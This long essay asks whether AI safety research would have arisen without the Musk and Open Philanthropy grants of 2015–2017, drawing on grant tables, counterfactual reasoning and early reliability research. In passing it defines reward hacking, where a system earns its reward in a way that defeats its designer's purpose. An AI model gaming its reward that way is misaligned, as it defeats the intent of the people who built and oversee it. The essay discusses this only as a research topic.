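# Would AI safety research have emerged without the philanthropic grants of 2015–2017?

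## What money was given, and what existed before it?

AI safety research is technical work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm. In 2014, two small institutes did almost all the work described as AI safety research. By 2016, more than fifty organisations had some programme on it, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of the field's budgets. In between, two donors made the first sizeable grants for the subject. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit. The other donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that draws on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and is now called Coefficient Giving. In the same years, deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, advanced quickly, and companies began to hire their own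 safety researchers. How much of the field depended on the grants is therefore an open question.

### Two strands of research

The term "AI safety" covers two different worries, and one is the reliability of present systems. An image classifier trained on daylight photographs may fail at night and still report full confidence. Staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, highlighted research on this type of problem in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). They wanted systems that either cope with an unfamiliar situation or detect that their models no longer apply, and systems that estimate their own uncertainty accurately and ask for help when it is high. In its 2015 call for proposals, FLI also asked for work on verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and validity (ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not misbehave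 anyway).

The other worry concerns the goals of future systems far more capable than any that existed in 2015. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that manages a factory, has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report of August 2015, stresses that such a machine would understand what people wanted. The danger is that it would pursue the precise but flawed goal its designers gave it. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend, and in 2015 people mostly discussed it in relation to such future systems.

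The strands overlap, since a method for learning human preferences from behaviour could help a household robot now and a far more powerful system later. But what counts as "the field" depends on the distinction between them. AI Impacts added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from machine superintelligence. It left out everyone who worked on verification, control or transparency for other reasons, because the relevance of such work is hard to assess and its budgets are hard to find. Its small totals therefore cover only a self-described community and don't show how much reliability research computer scientists were doing anyway.

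### The field at the end of 2014

That community spent $1.75 million in 2014, about half of it at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group at Oxford, and about half at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. FHI worked mainly on what it called macrostrategy, the big-picture study of humanity's long-term prospects, and did only a little technical research. MIRI did most of the technical research on the second strand.

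MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015, according to its *2014 review* (2015). It released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, and about 85 people had attended at least one of the workshops that outside groups ran on its research problems. Its research relied on mathematics and formal logic, with little emphasis on deep learning. MIRI believed it had open problems to offer but very few people to work on them.

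Besides these two, there were some new institutions and a handful of interested academics. Cambridge had its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Stanford had just begun a hundred-year study of AI's effects, but Open Philanthropy could not yet report a budget for either. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, had voiced concerns close to Bostrom's. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, advised Open Philanthropy on the subject, and both had met with MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy. So a few people trained in machine learning were thinking about the problem before there was grant money for it, but Open Philanthropy judged in 2015 that very little of the dedicated work came from researchers with real expertise in machine learning.

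In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. The panellists were on the whole sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. They did think it worth doing more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so they endorsed the first strand but doubted the premise of the second. In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, a MIRI researcher recalls that before 2014 colleagues in machine learning would squint and ask whether a superintelligent machine wouldn't simply realise that harming humans is wrong. This is one person's memory, in a fundraising appeal, but it fits Open Philanthropy's impression that mainstream computer scientists had paid the risks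 little attention.

Philanthropy also paid for much of this early work, and these donors would still have been there without the grants of 2015–17. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. About $250,000 of that came from the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel, including matching funds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, FLI and the Cambridge centre, and two other donors, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall, together put up $200,000 in matching funds. Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000. His earlier one-off gift of about $525,000 had let MIRI expand its research sooner than planned in 2013. *Timeline of AI safety* also lists Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the early years.

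### From *Superintelligence* to the end of 2017

Public attention came before the large sums. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and that year the physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk spoke to the press about their long-term worries about AI. MIRI noted that outreach on its core concerns had grown massively that year, mostly through the efforts of others.

In January 2015 the volunteer-run FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, wrote that the conference drew prominent people who had not previously shown interest in AI safety and seemed to lead many of them to take the issue more seriously. An open letter followed, calling for more research on keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial" as they grow more capable. The signatories included heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the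 founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier.

The signatories had not clearly endorsed research on loss of control. "Robust and beneficial" covers both strands, and the research priorities document that went with the letter mentioned loss of control as one item among many. Open Philanthropy said in its August report that it did not know how far the signatories saw themselves as endorsing research on that problem.

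Musk's gift came after the letter. Kumar (2015), in FLI's press release *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that seeing so many leading researchers agree moved him to commit $10 million. FLI then asked for proposals on short notice and received nearly 300, requesting about $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority in March, and around May it told FLI that it would add at least $1 million. A review panel met in late June. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams on FLI's behalf in *And the winners are…*, and most were due to start by September.

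Open Philanthropy's own programme began in 2016. That year its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced in the post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the year and a larger "bet" than any of its other focus areas, though not necessarily in dollars. In August the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), Russell's new centre at Berkeley, announced its launch grant. The largest award of the period, $30 million in general support, went in March 2017 to OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015. Open Philanthropy (2017) described that grant as the start of a partnership. When Open Philanthropy (2017) published a review of the FLI competition in April, the winning projects had been running for a year and a half. The programme also made grants to Montreal in July and to MIRI in October.

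### The sums

Most of the figures in the table come from the donors' own announcements, including Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) and *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017). The figures for George Mason, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, AI Impacts, Distill and UCLA come from a list that riceissa (2017) compiled that August. Where the list and the grant pages overlap, they differ only in the figure for FHI, by $1,425.

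| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI, for a research programme | $10 million |
| July 2015 | FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | 37 projects | about $7 million over up to three years, including $1.5 million for an Oxford–Cambridge policy centre |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI, for the same 37 projects | $1,186,000 (part of the $7 million) |
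| June 2016 | Open Philanthropy | George Mason University | $264,525 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| November 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | AI Impacts | $32,000 |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
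| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | $1,995,425 |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Distill, a machine-learning journal | $25,000 |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million over four years |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

The 2015 rows overlap, and press reports at the time confused them. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, treated the whole $7 million as part of Musk's $10 million, and Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that all $10 million was going to the 37 projects. Musk's share of the round was actually capped at $6 million from the outset, Open Philanthropy supplied the rest, and FLI kept $4 million of his gift for later.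 Some of the $7 million funded non-technical work, including the policy centre, a study of AI's economic impacts and a $136,000 project on human control of autonomous weapons. MIRI, the main technical group before 2015, announced in *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) that it had won $299,310, including $49,310 for AI Impacts.

Open Philanthropy's grants from June 2016 to October 2017 total about $46.3 million, of which 65% went to OpenAI. The other grants total $16.3 million, including $12.2 million for the technical groups at Berkeley, Montreal and MIRI. These totals are minimums because riceissa's list stops in August 2017. They also exclude general support for FLI of $100,000 in each of 2016 and 2017, which Open Philanthropy classified under global catastrophic risks. The 2016 grant was also meant to help with a news service and a campaign on nuclear weapons.

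Spending lagged behind awards, because universities take months to process grants and most of these ran for several years. AI Impacts estimated that the field, as it defined it, spent $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In February 2017 it forecast $10.5 million for that year, which it called a very loose guess. It assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. If that assumption is roughly right, the field's spending nearly doubled in 2015, before grantees spent any of the FLI money. AI Impacts attributed most of the 2015 increase to growth at MIRI and to the first researchers in industry, but its industry figures rest on informal conversations and a guessed cost of $300,000 per researcher.

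### Other donors, and the scale of industry

Musk and Open Philanthropy were not the only funders. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research foundation, gave £10 million in December 2015 for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. This was more than the entire FLI round, though it covered a much wider range of subjects than technical safety. The trust and FLI also helped pay for Russell's centre, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FHI had a research fellowship on machine superintelligence named after the investor Alexander Tamas. Its holder, Daniel Dewey, later helped run the FLI competition. Early in 2017 the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million centre, but its plans were still too vague for AI Impacts to say what it would do.

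All of these sums were small compared with what companies spent on AI itself. DeepMind's British accounts for 2016 show staff costs the equivalent of about $138 million, for some 400 employees. The whole FLI round, spread over three years, came to about a twentieth of that. Dewey told Vanian in 2015 that much of the research at companies such as Google and Baidu aimed to make AI perform better. He compared the field to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer works on the reactor's efficiency and another makes sure it doesn't blow up.

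## What does it mean to remove the money, and how could we tell the difference?

Nobody can rerun 2015 without the grants. Saying that AI safety research did or didn't depend on them is a counterfactual claim, one about what would have happened if a particular event had not occurred. The claim has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the event, and people who argue about the field's origins often have different events in mind.

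### Three histories without the money

The smallest change is to remove only the AI safety grants that FLI and Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2017. Without them, Bostrom still publishes *Superintelligence*, researchers still gather in Puerto Rico, and Thiel, Tallinn and McCaleb still give to MIRI. OpenAI still opens in December 2015, but it never gets Open Philanthropy's $30 million.

In a no-donors history, nobody gives money out of concern about AI risk. MIRI loses the contributions that kept it going, and OpenAI loses its founding gifts. Companies, universities and general science funders keep their budgets, so the question is whether any of them would have paid for the research for their own reasons.

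A no-ideas history also removes the people and their arguments. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded MIRI, never take up the subject, and nobody replaces them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work and reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit his writings, including a lengthy Harry Potter fan fiction, for their decision to join the field. All of that influence survives in the no-grants history. Some of it might also survive in the no-donors history, because writing fan fiction doesn't require a grant.

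| History | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No grants | The FLI round and Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants of 2015–17 | Earlier donors, OpenAI's founding gifts, the ideas, company budgets |
| No donors | All gifts that concern about AI risk motivated, in any year | The ideas, company budgets, general science funding |
| No ideas | Those gifts, and the people who made the case for worrying | Deep learning, ordinary engineering, science fiction |

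Two people can disagree about this and both be right, because they may be answering different questions. One says that companies would have studied the reliability of their models anyway, since customers don't want an unpredictable product. The other says that nobody would be working on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals if Yudkowsky and Bostrom hadn't spent years on the problem. The first claim is about reliability research in a history without the donors, and the second is about alignment research in a history without the ideas. Neither settles whether a $7 million grant competition mattered.

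### How much history has to change

The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out standards for this kind of reasoning in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Under their minimal-rewrite rule, the historian must change as few established facts as possible. Every extra change has further consequences, and after a few changes the outcome depends more on the historian's imagination than on the event being studied. Tetlock and Belkin also require the change to be consistent with the facts the historian keeps.

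The FLI half of the no-grants history meets these standards because it is easy to imagine Musk spending his $10 million on something else. Open Philanthropy is harder to remove. By the time of the FLI round, it had already made AI risk a priority and had a fortune to give away. If we remove its grants but leave that judgement unchanged, it presumably makes similar grants a year or two later, so a consistent version has to change the judgement too. Plausibly, its staff could have decided to wait because they thought the field had too few people trained in machine learning to use the money yet.

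A history without the donors requires many more changes, because Tallinn and Musk also helped to found institutions. If we remove their money but not their worry, we have to explain why rich people who feared a catastrophe spent nothing to prevent it. If we remove their worry too, we may also lose the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter, and we are no longer testing the effect of the money alone.

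A history without the ideas would differ from the actual one at dozens of points over at least fifteen years. It can still be worth thinking about, but a confident answer about it deserves much less trust than one about the FLI round.

### Causes with backups

An outcome can also be overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each sufficient to produce it, so removing one leaves the outcome in place. In the standard example, two marksmen hit a prisoner at the same instant. He would have died had either one missed, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither killed him. Philosophers distinguish this from pre-emption, where one marksman fires and a second would have fired a moment later if the first had not. An investigator who examines only the body will find no evidence of the second marksman, because he never fired.

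Grants raise the same difficulty. A grant may have paid the salary of a paper's author when a company, another donor or a university would have paid it otherwise. The records will show only the grant. MIRI's accounts of its own funding contain a mild example. MIRI planned to expand its research anyway, and McCaleb's large early gift let it do so sooner.

Some possible replacement funders look weak, at least for alignment. Transformer reports that US federal funding agencies have a limited appetite for alignment research, which is why most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. (Transformer has an interest here, since Open Philanthropy is its main funder.) *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field between 2005 and mid-2026, finds that government money eventually overtook philanthropy, around 2023, through national bodies such as the UK's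 AI Safety Institute. But that was eight years after the FLI round, and donors had already built up the field that governments were funding, so this spending can't show that governments would have stepped in without the donors.

Ideas can also have backups, since another scientist may reach the same result. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that two or more scientists usually make the same important discovery independently and at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought that many apparently unique discoveries were cases of pre-emption, in which a rival working toward the same result saw it in print and dropped the project.

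AI safety has some possible examples of this pattern. Russell and the AAAI panel each reached part of the case for safety research before there was any grant money. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion. The central ideas occurred to several people, decades apart. Yet no research field grew from Wiener's or Good's warnings for about forty years, so an idea's recurrence doesn't guarantee that anyone will build on it.

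Merton's argument also holds only if the discoverers were independent, which was hard to establish by 2015. Amodei and Steinhardt had both discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013, though they look like researchers from ordinary machine learning who came to the problem early. They still count as backup discoverers in a history without the grants, because their interest came before the grants. They are much poorer evidence about a history without the ideas, because nobody knows what they would have worked on had MIRI not existed. The same is true of almost anyone else who might have found the problem alone, since most such people had already heard of it.

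### Acceleration, redirection and addition

Even if we know the history and the backups, the money could have made a difference in several ways, which we can distinguish with some notation. Let A(t) be the amount of AI safety research under way at date t in actual history, measured for instance in full-time researchers, and let C(t) be the amount in the counterfactual history. Then A(t) − C(t) is the difference the money had made by date t.

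Acceleration means that the same research happens earlier than it would have without the money. If A(t) is the research done by time t with the money, and C(t) is the research that would have been done by then without it, then A(t) = C(t + L), where L is the lead in years.

Redirection means that the money leads people who would have done research anyway to work on different questions. To define it, we also have to track the same people's other work, which we write as A′(t) in actual history and C′(t) in the counterfactual. Under pure redirection, the hours that safety research gains equal the hours that other subjects lose, so A(t) − C(t) = C′(t) − A′(t).

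Addition covers research, people or institutions that the field would never have had without the money. Some part of A(t), which we can call N(t), is then missing from the counterfactual at every date.

All of these can happen together. If R(t) stands for work by people who would never have turned to safety but would have researched something else, then

A(t) = C(t + L) + R(t) + N(t).

Only the left-hand side is observable. A historian who counts researchers or papers in 2017 has one number, and many combinations of lead, redirection and addition fit it equally well. The count may also be wrong because some researchers relabel already-planned work as safety research to win a grant. Relabelling raises the measured value of A(t) without changing the research.

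A modest lead in time can look like a large difference in size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field would have grown by 30% a year without the money, and that the money brought everything forward by 18 months. Then A(t) = C(t + 1.5) = 1.3^1.5 × C(t) ≈ 1.48 × C(t), so the actual field is about 48% larger than the counterfactual one at any date. When the counterfactual field has 100 researchers, the actual one has 148. Ten years later, the figures are about 1,380 and 2,040. The gap has grown from 48 researchers to more than 650, but the lead is still 18 months, and the counterfactual field will eventually reach every one of these totals.

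In a case of pure addition, the money brings in 48 people who would never have done research, and they neither train nor attract anyone else. In the first year the field again has 148 researchers, instead of the 100 it would have had without the money. After ten years it has about 1,430 instead of 1,380, a difference of 3.5%. We could distinguish the two cases by how the field grows over time, if anyone can reconstruct that growth, but not by a count at a single point.

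The result is sensitive to the growth rate. AI Impacts' spending totals for the field roughly doubled each year from 2014 to 2016, and at that pace an 18-month lead would make the field about 2.8 times as large. But those totals can't be used as C(t), because by 2016 they include FLI's grants. Growth also has to stop eventually. If the field levels off at some natural size, the counterfactual field reaches that size 18 months after the actual one, and the two are the same size from then on.

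Extra safety research is most valuable if it arrives before the AI systems that need it. If the grants brought both the research and those systems forward by 18 months, safety research would have gained no time on them.

### Rival accounts of who built the field

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the boldest claim of credit for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members came to regard AI as one of the largest risks to humanity. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, Alexander lists among the movement's achievements that it founded AI safety and built it up "from nothing" until the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several company heads and hundreds of others endorsed it.

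He says he counts something as an achievement of effective altruism if the movement either paid for it or did the work. He also says that he is slightly conflating effective altruism with two neighbouring groups, the rationalists (the online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings) and people who expect AI to end badly. For example, he credits the movement with training models on human feedback, citing the fact that at least two of the six people on OpenAI's safety team who wrote the original paper were effective altruists. He halves the number of chickens that campaigns freed from cages because some of the campaigning groups had no tie to the movement, but he doesn't discount the founding of AI safety for other contributors.

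A rule of this kind divides credit among the people who took part. It gives the same result whether or not others were ready to replace them, so it can't measure A(t) − C(t). Alexander's claim also depends on the conflation, because effective altruism can have founded the field only if Yudkowsky and his readers count as part of the movement. Transformer says Yudkowsky founded MIRI about 25 years ago, while Alexander put the movement's age at about ten years in 2023. His claim therefore makes most sense when compared with the no-ideas history, which removes both the money and the people. It also fits the alignment strand much better than the reliability strand, which the AAAI panel had already called for.

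The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt tells much the same story, but as an accusation. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, she counts half a billion dollars that effective altruist organisations, chiefly Open Philanthropy, had put into an "AI existential risk" ecosystem since 2014, and says this shows how the subculture became so influential. She adds that Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the funds of FLI, and Open Philanthropy over 90% of those of the Center for AI Safety, the two groups behind the well-known open letters of 2023. A year later, in Techdirt's *2024*, she raised the total to $1.6 billion and counted hundreds of organisations.

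Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that in 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Weiss-Blatt calls the ecosystem top-down rather than grassroots. Open Philanthropy responded that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the scene is more fragmented than its critics think, and that a risk is no less serious because some rich people believe in it.

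These replies defend the donors' motives and the seriousness of the risk, but they don't address what would have existed without the money. Hundreds of separate groups can have no common plan and still depend on one donor. Weiss-Blatt's figures do establish that kind of dependence, but a donor's 90% share of a budget doesn't show whether someone else would have paid. Her argument imagines removing all the donors' money up to the present, and it concerns media coverage and proposals for regulation. Technical research in 2015–17 is a small part of what that money funded. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The total is about $51 million, about a tenth of her half a billion, and $30 million of it is a single grant to OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt could be right about the influence of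 later money on politics even if the early research grants made little difference, and the reverse is just as possible.

A scenario that circulated online in 2025 removes far more than the money. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. Hinton and Russell never worry, and nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival with roots in the safety community, don't exist. Cloud-computing firms still develop language models, some years late, as a dull product. Vendors tune them to keep to a customer's brand voice and later advertise "variance control" where real companies advertise safety. In 2026 a few laboratories start funding research on keeping systems to their intended objectives, because misbehaving models cost them money. Safety doesn't seem urgent until 2028, when it is probably too late.

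Even this bleak history contains safety research. Work on reliability appears about a decade after FLI's call for proposals, and concern about the goals of very capable systems hardly appears before the end. The author offers the history as a story rather than as evidence, which is fair because it breaks the minimal-rewrite rule several times. For example, European regulators push the sole maker of the most advanced chip-making machines into licensing its technology to other firms. The reader can't tell which consequences come from Yudkowsky's absence and which come from the extra changes.

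One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any replacement would probably look much like ours by 2025, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind. The idea of thinking machines was already widespread through philosophy classes, films about robot takeovers, the fame of the chess computer Deep Blue, and forecasts of when computers would match the brain. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but on this view he sped up meetings that others would have arranged later. The author answered that founders have a lasting influence on their firms, and that companies that were worried about safety from the start have behaved very differently from those that weren't.

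The two sides disagree mainly about the pace and character of AI development. They agree about safety research more than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both expect less attention to catastrophe and less alignment work. Neither side considers a scenario in which only the grants are removed, so someone who accepts the reply in full could still think that the FLI round was decisive or that it was a waste of money.

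### Evidence that could separate the histories

Rejected applicants are the closest available evidence of what would have happened without the grants. FLI turned down about seven of every eight proposals in 2015. If many of those researchers did the proposed work anyway, the winners probably could have too. Comparing the two groups tends to exaggerate the grants' effect, because reviewers chose the stronger proposals, and strong researchers find other money more easily. Comparing only projects just above and just below the funding cut-off reduces this bias, but the sample is small and the result holds only for marginal projects. The comparison can also understate the programme's effect, because both groups had read the same call for proposals. If the call made a rejected applicant think about AI safety for the first time, and she went on to work on it, her case will make the programme look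 unnecessary even though it changed her career.

Acknowledgements are easier to collect. Academic papers usually name the grants that supported them, so one can check which influential papers of the period the donors helped fund. But academics often thank every funder of their laboratory, including some whose money had little to do with the paper, and this inflates the donors' apparent role. Acknowledgements also miss influence that didn't come through a grant. A researcher at Google who took up safety after a conversation in Puerto Rico, for example, would have no grant to list. They also omit anyone who would have paid for the work if the donors had not.

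A researcher's earlier work is the best check on relabelling and redirection. Someone who had published on verification for a decade and won a safety grant to continue was probably not redirected by it, while a sharp change of subject after the award suggests redirection. This evidence tends to overstate continuity and understate the grants' effect, because funders look for applicants with relevant records and researchers can pursue a new question under an old title. What we can infer from earlier work also depends on which alternative history we are considering. MIRI's 2014 technical papers show that some alignment research didn't need the grants of 2015–17, but donors had paid for those papers too, so they can't show that the research would have survived in a history without donors.

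Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can confirm one. FLI's grants can't explain the field's growth in 2015, for instance, if the winners had not yet spent them. The grants might still explain some research that came before the money arrived, since people start projects when they expect funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that funding and research attention almost never arrive together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, had about 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while in governance the money came before the publications.

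That finding counts against the idea that research simply follows donations, but it has weaknesses. The grants don't include company salaries, so interpretability received much more than $1 million in funding. The dataset's event counts also depend on how thoroughly its compiler searched each period, as the compiler warns, and the search covered recent years in far more detail than the decade before 2015. The first technical research directions do multiply in the data in 2015–17, but deep learning took off and companies began to hire safety researchers in the same years, so the dates are consistent with every proposed explanation.

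Testimony is the only direct evidence of why people acted as they did, and every witness has an interest in the answer. Funders like to believe that their grants mattered. Scientists may prefer to say that they followed the problem rather than the money, though those who hope for another grant have a reason to credit the funder. Companies gain from presenting safety as their own idea. Most witnesses also stayed in the field, so we rarely hear from people who took a grant and then left. Statements made before the outcome was known, such as a grant application or a funder's written reasons, are better evidence than recollections ten years later.

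Testimony is nearly the only evidence about the no-ideas history, and it has a further limit. A researcher can truthfully report that Yudkowsky's fan fiction brought her into the field, but she can't know whether something else would have brought her there two years later if he had never written it.

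## Would progress in deep learning have prompted safety research by itself?

Practical need is the most obvious substitute for both the donors and the ideas. Companies deploy AI systems, the systems fail in front of customers, and someone pays to prevent a repeat. A researcher who came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's fan fiction might otherwise have come to it because a system she was building kept failing. If that process is strong enough, the grants of 2015–2017 at most sped up the emergence of safety research.

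### From failures to research budgets

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become more capable, and firms and agencies use them with less supervision.
2. Some of the systems fail where customers, journalists or regulators can see it.
3. The failures cost the owners money through lost sales, lawsuits or new rules.
4. The owners pay for research to prevent more failures.
5. That research is the same research the donors wanted.

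Leech (2020) wrote in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the economic incentive to solve safety problems grows as systems become more capable, and that ordinary legal liability discourages every harm short of an existential one.

The best-known early statement of the first two steps is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an agenda paper, which lists open research problems to draw other researchers to them. It named three trends that made accidents a more pressing subject. The first was the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a system's actions change the situations it meets next, which makes some existing safety problems harder and creates others. The second was the move to more complex agents and environments. A robot in a cluttered office can break more things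 than a program in a simple game, and an agent has to be fairly sophisticated before it can find a dangerous trick for collecting its reward. The third was increasing autonomy. A speech system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, but a machine that runs an industrial process can do damage before anyone can step in.

None of these trends depended on a safety grant. But they support only the first two steps, because the owner of a dangerous system won't fund safety research unless it has to pay for the damage. Suppose that research costing *c* a year lowers the annual chance of a failure by Δ, and that the failure would cost the owner *L* and everyone else *E*. A firm that considers only its own finances will pay for the research if Δ*L* > *c*, whereas society should want it if Δ(*L* + *E*) > *c*.

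For ordinary product failures, safety research that is worth funding for society is usually worth funding for the firm too. Suppose a failure would cost a product's maker $50 million, and research would cut the annual chance of failure from 10% to 4%. The research would save the firm an average of $3 million a year, so the firm should be willing to spend up to that much on it each year. Now suppose a disaster would destroy a company worth $100 billion and do $10 trillion of damage to others, and research would lower its annual chance by one in 100,000. On average, the research would save the firm $1 million a year and everyone else $100 million. If it cost $5 million a year, the total benefit would far exceed the cost, but the firm would lose money on it because the firm's own losses in a disaster can't exceed what it owns.

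Competition weakens the incentive further. If a firm publishes a general theory of how to give machines the right goals, its rivals can use it for free, so each firm has a reason to wait for another to fund the work. This problem doesn't arise when a firm fixes its own product. A firm also has to believe that Δ is above zero, and few executives would have budgeted for a loss of control that even the AAAI panel doubted.

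If the argument is right, we should find plenty of early research on the reliability of existing systems, but little on the goals of very capable systems until such systems exist and misbehave.

### Research that neither donor started

Researchers did a good deal of work on reliability before FLI's winners could spend anything. Aviation is the best example of demand leading to such research. By 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration had been paying for several years for ACAS X, new software that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. That year a team from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins published proofs about when its advice is safe, and found cases in which the advice conflicted with their safety theorem. The regulator knew what harm a failure could cause and paid for research to prevent it. But the software calculated its advice from a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters,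 so the demand had nothing to do with deep learning.

Safe reinforcement learning also had its own literature. Javier García and Fernando Fernández, of the public Carlos III University in Madrid, surveyed it in 2015, covering methods that went back to the 1990s. Some change what the system tries to maximise, so that it avoids rare disasters as well as seeking a high average reward. Others restrict what it may try while it is learning. Researchers had a practical motive for this work, because a helicopter can't learn to hover by crashing repeatedly.

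Work on adversarial examples began with a puzzle about how neural networks work, not with a product failure. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google, New York University and elsewhere reported that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. A year later, Szegedy and two Google colleagues, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens, published a fast way to make such images and showed that training on them made networks more resistant. The researchers were motivated mainly by scientific curiosity, and their employer let them pursue it. This is good evidence that the research didn't need safety donors.

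Fairness research has a stronger link to public failures. Computer scientists, some of them at Microsoft, were publishing formal definitions of fair classification by 2012, and the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2014. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google apologised, and reporters found more than two years later that the service had simply stopped using the label. A company may therefore respond to even an embarrassing, widely reported failure with a patch instead of research, which is a weakness in the fourth step.

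Interpretability research is older than any of the donors' institutions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), cited work from 1975 on programs that explained their own reasoning. Those programs followed explicit logical rules, so they could print out the steps they had taken. Neural networks performed far better but produced no such record. DARPA concluded that the problem of explainability was partly a result of AI's success, which is close to the demand argument. It also cited recent attempts to solve the problem, including a 2014 method for visualising the layers of an image-recognition network.

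There was much less research on AI systems' goals than on their reliability. In 2016, before FLI's grants had funded much research, Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work on each of the safety problems they discussed. They found a sizeable literature on safe exploration (learning without disastrous experiments) and distributional shift (coping with situations unlike the training data). They found less on side effects and on reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They suggested that these problems may have received so little study because they become likely only with complex environments and sophisticated agents. This fits the demand argument well, but it also suggests that demand for research on goals would have arrived later than demand for research on reliability.

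### Counting the published research

Whether these strands already amount to "AI safety research" depends partly on how the term is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On this view, a study of fair lending software counts as much as a study of superintelligence, and the field plainly existed before 2015. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the view appealing but argue that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their field.

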